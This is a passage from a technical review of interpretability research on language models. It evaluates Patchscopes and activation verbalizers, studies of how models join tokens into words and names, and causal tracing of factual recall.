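The Patchscopes figures are also unstable. When Li and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with the runs in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still well below the text-only result. On athletes' sports, Patchscopes rose from 0.73 to 0.86 and overtook the text-only score of 0.76. The ranking on that task is therefore unreliable, since it depends on how the runs are scheduled.

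This control shows that the questions are flawed, but it doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the information. The state at "France" might contain information about the euro, and the results in the table could still be the same. Patchscopes' lower score is unsurprising, because it received only a single vector, while the text-only model received every word.

### Reconstructing the text from a hidden state

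A verbalizer doesn't receive the source text, so it could answer from that text only if the hidden states preserved it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct passages from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15. They trained these models on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text for search engine research.

Reconstructions from the states of all tokens were almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. With a single state, the best model scored only 13, but its mistakes could still preserve part of the meaning. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the year and the kind of place but not the place itself.

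Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. Starting from a single state, it scored 0.44 on currencies, compared with 0.31 for Patchscopes, but only 0.49 on athletes' sports, compared with 0.73. Patchscopes had an advantage because a right answer from any of 32 target layers counted. When Li and colleagues limited it to source layer 15 and one target layer, Patchscopes scored between 0.06 and 0.16, and the reconstructions did better on five of the six kinds of fact.

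A verbalizer could therefore recover part of the text and answer from its own knowledge, which researchers call *text inversion*. The experiment shows that this is possible, but not that Patchscopes does it. If a hidden state preserves only the words of a name, the verbalizer could still write a fluent biography from it before the inspected model has looked up anything about the person.

### People whom only the inspected model has learned about

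For a stricter test, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They generated 500 biographies and interviews per person and fine-tuned the inspected model, but not the verbalizer, on these texts. They then gave the inspected model the prompt "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the verbalizer about the resulting hidden states.

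PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, the facts suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and plays cricket. The Shuffled version reassigns the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the Fantasy version, everything is made up, including Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

With Llama on the original version, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. On the Shuffled version, LIT got only 3% right. When Li and colleagues scored its answers for the Shuffled model against the countries from the *original* version, 94% matched. LIT had evidently recovered the names from the hidden states and guessed a country that suited them, even though the inspected model had learned a different one.

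Patchscopes did somewhat better than LIT on two kinds of Shuffled fact, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. Luck probably explains most of this, because an ordinary Llama model scored 0.19 on both when Li and colleagues gave it only the text and as many attempts per question as Patchscopes had.

On the Fantasy version, both readouts scored zero on all six kinds of fact. The inspected model had learned the facts, since it completed sentences about these people with 0.50 to 0.92 accuracy, depending on the kind of fact.

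The zeros may partly reflect the unfamiliar vocabulary, since the verbalizer would have had to produce "Zephyrball", a word it had never encountered. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Shuffled facts use ordinary words and LIT scored at most 0.08 on those. A more serious possibility is that the hidden states did not contain the facts. "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention sport, so the inspected model may not have retrieved his favourite sport from its weights, in which case even a perfect readout should fail.

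A linear probe gives some evidence that the hidden states partly encoded the facts. Li and colleagues tested this on a larger Fantasy set, with 200 people and ten possible answers for each kind of fact. They trained the probe on the hidden states for 160 people and tested it on the other 40, where it was right 18% to 38% of the time. Chance would be about 10% if the answers were equally common.

### Facts that only the verbalizer has learned

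Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the verbalizer on the Fantasy facts and taking hidden states from a Llama model that had not been trained on them. A faithful readout should score zero, because the inspected model does not contain these facts. Patchscopes scored between 0.24 (countries) and 0.50 (board games), and LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45.

In a test where both models had learned Fantasy facts, Patchscopes scored 0.18 to 0.47. It did worse than in the reversed test on five of the six kinds of fact, so teaching the inspected model had no visible benefit. Some of the correct answers in both tests were probably lucky guesses, since a verbalizer that has learned the ten Fantasy sports has a good chance of naming the right one in 32 attempts. But the answer came from the verbalizer whether it recognised the name or guessed from the list.

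They found similar results when they described the names of the Shuffled people layer by layer, as in the Diana experiment. If the verbalizer had not learned about these people, the overlap between its descriptions and the correct ones stayed between 0.05 and 0.07 over the first ten layers, whether or not the inspected model had learned about them. If both models had learned about them, the overlap rose from 0.33 at layer 1 to 0.38 at layer 5, then fell to 0.21 at layer 10. This curve resembles the one for real names in Vicuna. However, the correct descriptions here were made up of countries and favourite things, so the test measured knowledge about a person, not whether the model had identified the person.

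One of their results is more favourable to Patchscopes. They gave the inspected model a list of facts about a Shuffled person, ending with "Their name is", and read its hidden states with a verbalizer that had learned only the original version. At layers 30 and 31, close to the output, the verbalizer produced part of the right name in 14% of cases, but never the full name. It never produced any part of the name when the inspected model had also learned only the original version. Li and colleagues discount this result because the two models share a representation space, so the verbalizer merely finished what the inspected model was about to write. That is probably right, but it means the partial names came from the inspected model.

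### When the text contradicts the usual answer

In PersonaQA, the answer never appears in the source text. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used source texts that state an unusual answer, such as "Here is a purple broccoli". They inserted the hidden state of "broccoli" in place of "x" in a question asking whether the colour of x is green or purple, and counted how often the verbalizer answered "purple".

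The test used 1,146 nouns and the two colours that most often occur with each in a large sample of web text. The source text always gave the second most common colour. For each of four models, a noun counted as "biased" if the model, given no other context, chose the most common colour regardless of the order of the options. Patchscopes reported the stated colour less often for biased nouns than for the others. The drop ranged from 11.84% to 28.47% and averaged 18.84%.

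Gong and colleagues also proposed a correction, which they call BALOR. It runs the question a second time with the noun typed in and no hidden state inserted, which shows what the verbalizer would answer by default. It then subtracts this default from the scores of the patched run:

$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, l(y \mid T) - \alpha\, l(y \mid T^*)\big]$$

Here $l(y \mid T)$ is the score of token $y$ in the patched run, $l(y \mid T^*)$ is its score in the run with the typed noun, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "green" scores 3 points higher than "purple" when the noun is typed, but only 1 point higher in the patched run. The hidden state has moved the verbalizer towards purple, but not far enough to change its answer. With $\alpha = 1$, purple's lead becomes $2 \times (-1) - (-3) = 1$, and the answer changes to purple.

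The correction helped all four models on the biased nouns:

| Model | Stated colour, plain Patchscopes | Stated colour, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.05% | 49.39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.10% | 71.66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.40% | 56.42% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.20% | 73.45% |

Guessing randomly between the two colours would score about 50%, so plain Patchscopes did worse than chance with every model. This is good evidence that the verbalizer's prior associations can override the information in the inserted state.

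The evidence for the correction is weaker. The right answer in these tests was always the less common colour, so any method that suppresses the usual answer would score well. A fairer test would also include green broccoli and broccoli of no stated colour. Gong and colleagues also patched at only one layer per model, between layers 11 and 24, so their results reveal little about the first few layers, where models combine the tokens of a name.

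### Verbalizers that learn to read

Not every readout fails equally on PersonaQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, rebuilt the Shuffled version with 100 people and used verbalizers trained on much more varied data, about a million examples. That training included neither the invented people nor any hidden states from a fine-tuned model. On three open models, these verbalizers answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer, which is essentially a Patchscope. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered correctly 35% of the time.

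The inspected models answered open questions about the people with more than 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so it is unclear how high a readout could score. Training may also have made the verbalizers better at guessing, since an answer that names a common food is more likely to be right than a rambling one. The cleanest way to rule out guessing is to run the same text through models that have learned different things.

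*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of verbalizers trained together with a second network that rebuilds the hidden state from the description. The experimenters made three versions of each of four base models, one concealing the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". All three versions received the same user message. The descriptions included the correct secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions and another version's word at 2.8% at most. The user's message can't explain this difference, so the descriptions must depend partly on what each version had learned.

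### What the description of Diana can support

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already warned that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the new results don't contradict their stated claim. But the results show that the problem is large in practice, so the biographical details in Diana's description are not evidence that the hidden state at layer 6 contained them.

The evidence about Diana's identity is better. The verbalizer had the same knowledge of her at every layer, so that knowledge alone can't explain why its output changed from a country to Diana. However, the target layer also changed from row to row.

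Identifying one person out of a million takes only about 20 bits, far less information than describing them. A verbalizer that already encodes facts about that person can supply the rest. The experiment can therefore show that Diana's identity was recoverable from the state, but not that her biography was stored there.

The experiment also leaves open whether Vicuna had resolved the name by layer 6 or the state merely preserved its words, and text inversion makes the second possibility quite plausible. An experimenter could distinguish the two by teaching only the inspected model that "Tobin Marsk" is another name for Will Smith. If a Patchscope then describes the actor when given the state at "Marsk", the inspected model must have connected the alias to him by that layer, because the verbalizer was never taught the link. The verbalizer also wouldn't need any new vocabulary to describe him.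 Unlike the Fantasy facts, this would test whether the model identifies a person, not whether it retrieves facts about them.

### Controls for a readout

A convincing Patchscopes result now needs most of the following controls. The most important ones depend on whether the result is used to claim that a state contains something or that it doesn't.

- **Text only.** Give the verbalizer the source text and the question without any hidden state. If it can answer, a correct readout shows at most that the state preserved the relevant part of the text.
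- **Default answer.** Type the last word of the name into the target prompt, and separately insert a state from an unrelated text, to learn what the verbalizer produces by default.
- **Equal attempts.** Choose the source and target layers before the test, or give the baseline as many attempts as the readout.
- **Same text, different knowledge.** Run one text through two versions of the inspected model that have learned different facts. The description should change with the facts.
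- **A verbalizer without the facts.** Test the mismatch in both directions, as Li and colleagues did. Using an unrelated model is harder. When they had Ministral describe Llama's states, LIT's accuracy on currencies fell from 0.79 to zero. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model reads its own states more easily because it already works in the same representation space, so failure by an outside verbalizer proves little. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results across model families, using a trained adapter for each inspected model.
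- **Rewording and repetition.** Li and colleagues asked LIT about a New Zealand coin and added that the currency must be the shekel, and it agreed. Repeated sampling can filter out some errors. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, raised accuracy on a secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, though this left just 19.4% of the items. Agreement doesn't reveal the source of an answer, however, since a biased verbalizer may call broccoli green every time.
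- **A check on failures.** Before concluding that information is absent, try a stronger readout. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained one model to reconstruct text from a hidden state and had another answer questions using only that text. On Llama 3.1 8B this scored 0.608, compared with 0.027 for Patchscopes, so a failed Patchscope is very weak evidence that a state is empty.
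- **Intervention.** Change the state in the original run and check whether the inspected model's answer changes as the description predicts, since the model may never use what a readout can recover.

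## Patching and probing the joining of tokens into words and names

Intervening in the original run avoids the risk that a verbalizer itself joins the tokens of a name, but it requires a standard for what a correctly joined representation looks like. There is no obvious standard for "Diana, Princess of Wales", but the model's vocabulary provides one for many ordinary words.

### Comparing a whole word with its fragments

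The word "table" is a single token in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. An experimenter can bypass the tokenizer and give the model "ta" and "ble" instead. If the model joins the pieces correctly, its hidden state at "ble" should be close to the one it produces for the intact word. In their experiments, Busigin and Pinter measure this closeness with a score called canonicity, the cosine similarity between the two hidden states at the second-to-last layer. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

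Split words with higher canonicity scores also tend to lead to the same prediction as the intact word. The most likely next token matched 78% of the time in the highest-scoring fifth of split words, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The prediction depends heavily on where the word is split. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations that fit "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

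To separate the effects of attention from those of the feed-forward layers, Busigin and Pinter paired splits that succeeded with splits that failed. Some pairs share their last piece. For example, "po" and "or" give a canonicity of 0.91 for "poor", while "err" and "or" give only 0.48 for "error". The hidden state at "or" starts out identical in both runs, so any later difference must come from the earlier piece through attention. Other pairs share their first piece, such as "fo" and "lder" (0.94) and "fo" and "od" (0.51). Attention then brings in almost the same information in both runs, and the difference comes from the last piece and how the model processes it. Busigin and Pinter used more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

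### What attention carries and what the feed-forward layer does with it

Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching to copy one component's output from the last piece of the successful split into the failed run. They measured how far the patch moved the final hidden state towards the successful word. A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means the failed run now represents "poor" as well as the successful run did.

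For pairs with the same last piece, patching had no effect before layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero). Patching the attention output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. The patch also increased how often the model's top prediction matched the one after the intact word, from 3.5% to 27.6%, whereas a vector from an unrelated word raised this only to 3.9%.

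For pairs with the same first piece, patching attention at layer 1 closed 1% of the gap, while patching that layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention carries a signal about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the information already at that position.

The signal is weak and doesn't contain the finished word. Three attention heads carry most of it, and the vectors they write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the intact word's token vector. Zeroing the feed-forward output at layer 1 lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing it at layer 0 caused similar damage. Removing any one feed-forward output after layer 3 had little effect.

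Attention brings in information from earlier tokens in any text, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the test with ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences and 50.8% for split words. Layer 1 therefore matters more for word fragments than for loosely connected words. Pairs like "hot dog" and "sick dog", where the first word changes the meaning of the second, would be a harder test and would provide more evidence about names.

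### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to join. Busigin and Pinter measured this by patching the entire hidden state at the last piece and finding the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, that layer was 2 for words in two pieces, 5 for three and 6 for six. The middle pieces help by picking up information about the first piece and passing it on. When they replaced the hidden states of all the middle pieces with those from the failed run, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% for words in three pieces and 21% for five.

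Twelve models from eight families all showed the two stages, but over very different depths. The table gives the layer at which patching closed 80% of the gap in seven of these models.

| Model | Position encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
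| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned absolute | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned absolute | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter estimate that joining tokens into words and names takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding and 5 to 10 in models with learned absolute positions. Position encoding is how a model tracks token order. With learned absolute positions, the model adds a separate learned vector for each position. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the result depends on how far apart two tokens are. ALiBi, another method, lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens.

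They suggest that a rotary attention head can pick out the preceding token directly, whereas a model with learned positions first has to identify it. This is plausible but untested. Size doesn't explain the split, since GPT-J and OPT 6.7B are about equally large, and training data doesn't explain it either, since GPT-J and GPT-Neo share the same data. But no two of the twelve models differ only in position encoding.

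If joining is mostly settled this early, an early hidden state should already show whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a linear probe. They subtracted the average state of failed splits from that of successful ones and scored new states by how far they lay along the resulting direction. They evaluated the probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across all twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

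These figures somewhat overstate how well the probe works, because the test left out the middle 60% of words and kept only clear successes and failures. No word appeared in both the training and test data, but words in the two sets could share a last piece. The probe may therefore have partly learned that words ending in a piece like "d" usually fail.

A more basic limitation is that the method depends on words that have their own token. Rare words and most full names, for which joining matters most, do not have one.

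### Words and names without a token of their own

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 words that the tokenizer always splits and made nonwords by shuffling their pieces, keeping pieces that typically begin or end words in those positions. A classifier labelled each hidden state as word or nonword based on the four most similar training examples. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy at the last piece was close to chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last piece it reached only 61%, so the classifier was evidently responding to complete words and not just to pieces that often occur together.

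Another experiment used a Patchscope that prompts the model to repeat a word twice, with the hidden state of the word's last piece in place of the word. The model wrote out all the pieces correctly in 64% of cases when the state came from the best layers, 5 to 7. For 22.6% of words, it failed with the state from every layer.

Information about the separate tokens seems to fade at about the same time. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to recover the current token and the three before it from a single hidden state, then tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2 7B completed correctly. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, but it did not at other tokens. The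 last tokens of multi-token words showed the same drop.

"Erasure" is a slightly misleading word for this, because Llama 2 7B could still spell out most multi-token words from their last hidden state at layers 5 to 7. Information about the tokens must therefore survive in a form that probes trained on ordinary text don't detect. Together, the two studies suggest that the model replaces its record of the separate tokens with something that identifies the whole word, as we would expect if it joins them.

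Erasure is a poor detector of joined words, though, and a name that shows no erasure may still have been joined. Feucht and colleagues scored token sequences by how much the probes' confidence dropped between layers 1 and 9. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they included less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences picked out were words or names.

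Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) ran the closest counterpart to the repetition test for names in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They trained a vector that prompts a model to write out a name from one inserted hidden state, and tested it on names from news articles. The best models reproduced about 65% of the names exactly. With Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the method recovered only 9% of random three-token sequences. How often a name occurred in a large sample of training text mattered more than how many tokens it had.

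Some of the errors are more informative than the successes because the output identified a plausible referent, not just a string of tokens. The state for "Rangoon" produced "Yangon", which is the same city, and the state for "Major" produced "John Major", but both counted as failures. As always with this kind of readout, the layers after the insertion may have supplied the other name.

Morand and colleagues also looked for the place where Phi-2 finishes building a name's representation and did not find one. Disabling a single attention or feed-forward block after the first layer had no noticeable effect on the final representation. They conclude that the representation builds up gradually, although the result could also occur if one block performs a decisive step and others can compensate when it is disabled.

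### How local the early layers are

Before a model can join two tokens, attention has to look at the right one. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that part of this ability is visible in the weights of the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text. They split the attention score in the first layer into six terms, one of which depends mainly on which two tokens are involved:

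$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W^{QK} e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the vectors of the current and the earlier token, $W^{QK}$ is the matrix an attention head uses to compare them, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are rescaling factors. For a given current token, we can use this term to rank the whole vocabulary as candidates for the earlier token. In one head, the top two for "iens" were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The top three for "Jackson" were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". This head's scores distinguished common token pairs from rare ones with an average AUROC of 0.88. Other terms, which depend on position, raise the scores of nearby tokens.

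The weights show where a head tends to attend, but not whether later layers use the information it retrieves. When Busigin and Pinter patched the entire hidden state after layer 1 in GPT-2 XL, they closed only 2.3% of the gap. GPT-2 XL is much larger than the model Kamoda and colleagues analysed, but the contrast suggests that a model can attend to the right token well before it has joined the two tokens. The weight analysis also doesn't explain how the head avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are complete words.

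Early layers might mostly join tokens into words and names. In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 study by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of how models recall facts about athletes, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether early layers specialise in recent tokens on all kinds of text. They recorded hidden states on long passages, cut each passage to its last five or ten tokens and ran the model again. If early layers used only recent tokens, the final token's hidden states in the two runs should be nearly identical in those layers and diverge later. The team subtracted the average hidden state before comparing them, because all hidden states share a large component that would make any two look similar.

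The states were more similar in early layers, and the similarity declined gradually over the first ten or so. However, it was below 1 from the start, and usually not close to 1 even with ten tokens of context. The team concluded that early layers "somewhat (but not fully)" specialise in recent tokens. Keeping only the current token gave much lower similarity even after the first layer, so the tokens nearest to it matter immediately. After the first layer, losing distant context had almost no effect on words and word fragments, but it had more effect on commas, full stops and common words such as "and".

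The difference between token types fits detokenization well, since a fragment means little until the model has combined it with its neighbours. The evidence that separate layers handle nearby and distant context is weaker, because much of the distant context also seems to arrive within the first ten layers, while the model is still joining tokens. Early layers clearly favour nearby tokens, but the rest of the text can influence a name before the model has finished resolving it.

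### Layer 1 or layer 6?

Busigin and Pinter place the joining of two-piece words mainly at layer 1, but the Patchscopes descriptions of "Diana, Princess of Wales" did not reach Diana until layer 6. Results for other words and names fall at various depths:

| Test | Items | Model | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching closes 80% of the gap | Words split into two pieces | Llama 2 7B | 2 |
| Patching closes 80% of the gap | Words split into six pieces | Llama 2 7B | 6 |
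| Patchscope repeats the word | Words without their own token | Llama 2 7B | 5–7 (best) |
| Logit lens finds the word | Words split into two to five pieces | Llama 2 7B | 15 (best) |
| Linear probe identifies the entity | Names in sentences | Llama 2 7B | 6–8 (best) |
| Patchscope describes the person | "Diana, Princess of Wales" | Vicuna 13B | 6 (first) |

The logit lens result comes from another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. They split words that normally have one token and checked whether the hidden state at the last piece was closest to the original word's input vector. The best layer was far later than in the patching experiments. Since both used the same model and much the same kind of word, most of that difference must come from the method.

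A successful patch at layer 2 shows that the last piece already carries enough information for the remaining 29 layers to produce the word. A vector that held "po" and "or" side by side without joining them might also pass this test. The logit lens is a much stricter test because it requires the hidden state to resemble the word's input vector, and a model could join the pieces without ever producing that resemblance. Patching therefore shows when the information arrives, while a readout shows when it takes a particular form. Removing single feed-forward outputs shows that the result depends on the first few layers, but backup routes could hide a contribution from later ones.

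Length also explains part of the gap. Diana's full name has at least five tokens, including the comma. In Llama 2 7B, words of five or six tokens also take until about layer 6 to be joined, as measured by patching. Comparing this with Vicuna 13B is reasonable because the two models come from the same family and both use rotary encoding. Layer 6 is not a general figure, since in GPT-2 XL even a four-token word takes until layer 17.

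Names may also need further processing after attention gathers their tokens. In the study of athletes, Google DeepMind found that attention in layers 0 and 1 brought the first name to the position of the surname, and feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then mapped the pair to the athlete's sport. Because this mapping includes retrieving the fact, it doesn't show when the model had identified the athlete.

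The experiments therefore appear to conflict mostly because they measure different things. Patching could settle the question directly for Diana. An experimenter would take the hidden state at "Wales" from a run with Diana's name, insert it at successive layers into a run with "Catherine, Princess of Wales", and find the first layer at which the model answers questions about the person as it would for Diana. The experimenter would also have to block later tokens from attending to "Catherine", because the model could otherwise still read the name there.

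### Is joining a lookup?

A model can hardly avoid storing some association between a word's tokens and its meaning. Feucht and colleagues point out that the meaning of "patrolling" can't be inferred from the tokens "pat" and "rolling". The model might have an entry for the exact token sequence, or it might work out the spelling first and use that to find the word.

Words split into unfamiliar pieces are a good test of these two possibilities. The tokenizer normally turns "cats" into one token, so the sequence "ca" and "ts" must have been rare in Llama 2's training data, and a table of exact sequences should have no entry for it. Yet the original word could be read with the logit lens in at least one layer for 93.2% of such splits, and for 66% of words with typos. This is the best evidence against a simple table of N-grams. If the model does work out the spelling, that intermediate result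 would be the same however the word was split, and only the last step would be a lookup. But none of these experiments swapped a spelling inside the model, and failures such as "err" and "or" suggest that any such general procedure is unreliable.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the model retrieves words from an "inner lexicon" in its feed-forward layers. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that most resembled the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers. The logit lens then recovered the word in 18% of cases, down from 85%, while removing random outputs made little difference. This is partly circular, because they used the logit lens both to select the outputs and to score the result. In a second test, which was independent of the logit lens, they split country names and asked for the capital. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when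 they removed the selected outputs, and to 74% when they removed random ones.

These outputs clearly matter, but they aren't necessarily dictionary entries. A feed-forward layer that combined the meaning of "eat" with a general representation of "-ing" would also produce something resembling "eating".

Busigin and Pinter take the opposite view of the mechanism. They scaled the feed-forward output at layer 1 and found that canonicity rose smoothly as the scaling factor went from 0 to 1. They conclude that the layer does not retrieve words as discrete entries. This doesn't follow, because they scaled the output after the layer had produced it. Even a vector from a perfect dictionary would have a gradually increasing effect if one added a tenth of it, then a fifth, and so on. Varying the *input* gradually from one word to another would be a better test, since a discrete table should switch abruptly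 between entries.

Another approach tests whether a word's representation is simply the sum of its parts. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, took 3,432 words that could be split into two known tokens, ran each token through the model separately and added the resulting vectors. They then fitted a rotation from these sums to the whole-word vectors and tested whether it identified the right word for words not used in the fit. In two of the six models, Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums matched the whole words well through most of the network. In Falcon and Qwen 2.5 the match weakened in later layers, and in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 it was moderate at the input and vanished almost immediately.

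When both pieces were in the same input, the two Llama models also showed a close match in their middle layers. Peng and colleagues suggest that this may indicate more memorisation. It may also mean only that the second piece already contained the joined word by then, so the sum would resemble the word however the model had joined it. Their comparison of word types is more informative. Words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", matched better than roots such as "limit", as one would expect if models reuse the meanings of parts where they can and store the rest.

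For names, a sum of parts would be actively misleading. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that a Michael Duncan does. The model has to respond to the *combination* of first name and surname. Google DeepMind tested whether individual neurons do this in one step, using a measure of how much a neuron's activation $E$ depends on the combination:

$$E(A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

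Here $A$ means that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan. The value is zero if the two names contribute independently and positive if the neuron responds specially to the pair. For a typical athlete, only about 23% of the total effect came from neurons that detected the combination themselves and passed their output directly to the attention head that reads out the sport. Interrupting the connections between the feed-forward layers also significantly impaired the model. A single layer of name detectors therefore can't explain these results.

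The team's alternative was that early layers give each name a distinctive code, different from the code of any other name that shares a token with it, and later layers look the code up. To test this, they swapped athletes' surnames, so that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan became Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the feed-forward layers simply added a contribution from each part of a name, the average output for the two real names would equal the average for the two swapped names. On a scale where 0 means the averages are equal and 1 means they differ as much as those of unrelated names, most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, whereas layers with random weights scored 0.2 to 0.4. So trained layers do make a name distinct from its parts. But a general coding step should process known and unknown names alike, whereas known names produced larger feed-forward outputs. The layers that build the code apparently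 contain some knowledge of particular people, which fits stored entries spread over several layers better than separate coding and lookup stages.

A table of names cannot be enough by itself, however, because many names are ambiguous. When a model reaches "Space" in "Space Needle", it cannot yet retrieve anything about Seattle, since the next word might be "Station" or "Jam". Feucht and colleagues note that other names become clear before they end, as "The Eiffel Tower" probably does by "The Eiff". Even a complete name may be ambiguous. Sakata and colleagues found that mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input of Llama 2 7B but clearly separated by layer 8. For ambiguous names in general, a score of how well mentions group by entity rose from 0.38 to 0.87 over the same layers. A fixed entry for "Georgia" would give both the same representation,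 so the model must also use the surrounding text, all of which it had already read in this experiment.

Conversely, one thing can have several names, and the model handled this less well. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B when various organisations were founded, using different names for each. When an organisation's names were similar, the most common answer made up 71% of responses on average, compared with 39% when they were very different. The model probably keeps partly separate representations of many organisations in the second group under their different names, since the answers should otherwise agree much more often. Those organisations may also be more obscure, which could explain the gap between the groups.

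## Tracing the retrieval of a stored fact

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to join the tokens of the name, retrieve the city, and bring it to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. The city can't be worked out from the words "Space Needle", so a model that answers correctly must have stored the fact. Such prompts show what retrieval looks like inside a model, and therefore which internal signs can't be evidence of reasoning.

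### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, followed such facts through GPT-2 XL with a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the token vectors of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
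3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one saved hidden state and lets the later layers continue from there.

The effect of a hidden state is the probability that it recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points, the most for any state in the middle of the model. Restoring feed-forward outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

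Restoring a hidden state can recover the answer "Seattle" even if that state does not contain it. The noise hides the name, so the restored state may supply only the identity of the Space Needle, from which later layers may retrieve the city. To test this, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the feed-forward outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring those from higher layers mostly still did. The effect of the early states therefore depends on what the middle feed-forward layers add. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers receive an encoding of the subject and output facts about it, which attention in higher layers copies to the end of the prompt.

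They then tried to change facts at the place they had found. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a table that maps keys to values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the key $k_*$ that the name produces, finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

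Here $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and changes the other stored entries as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This is weak evidence about where the old fact was stored, because ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%.

### Attention knockout

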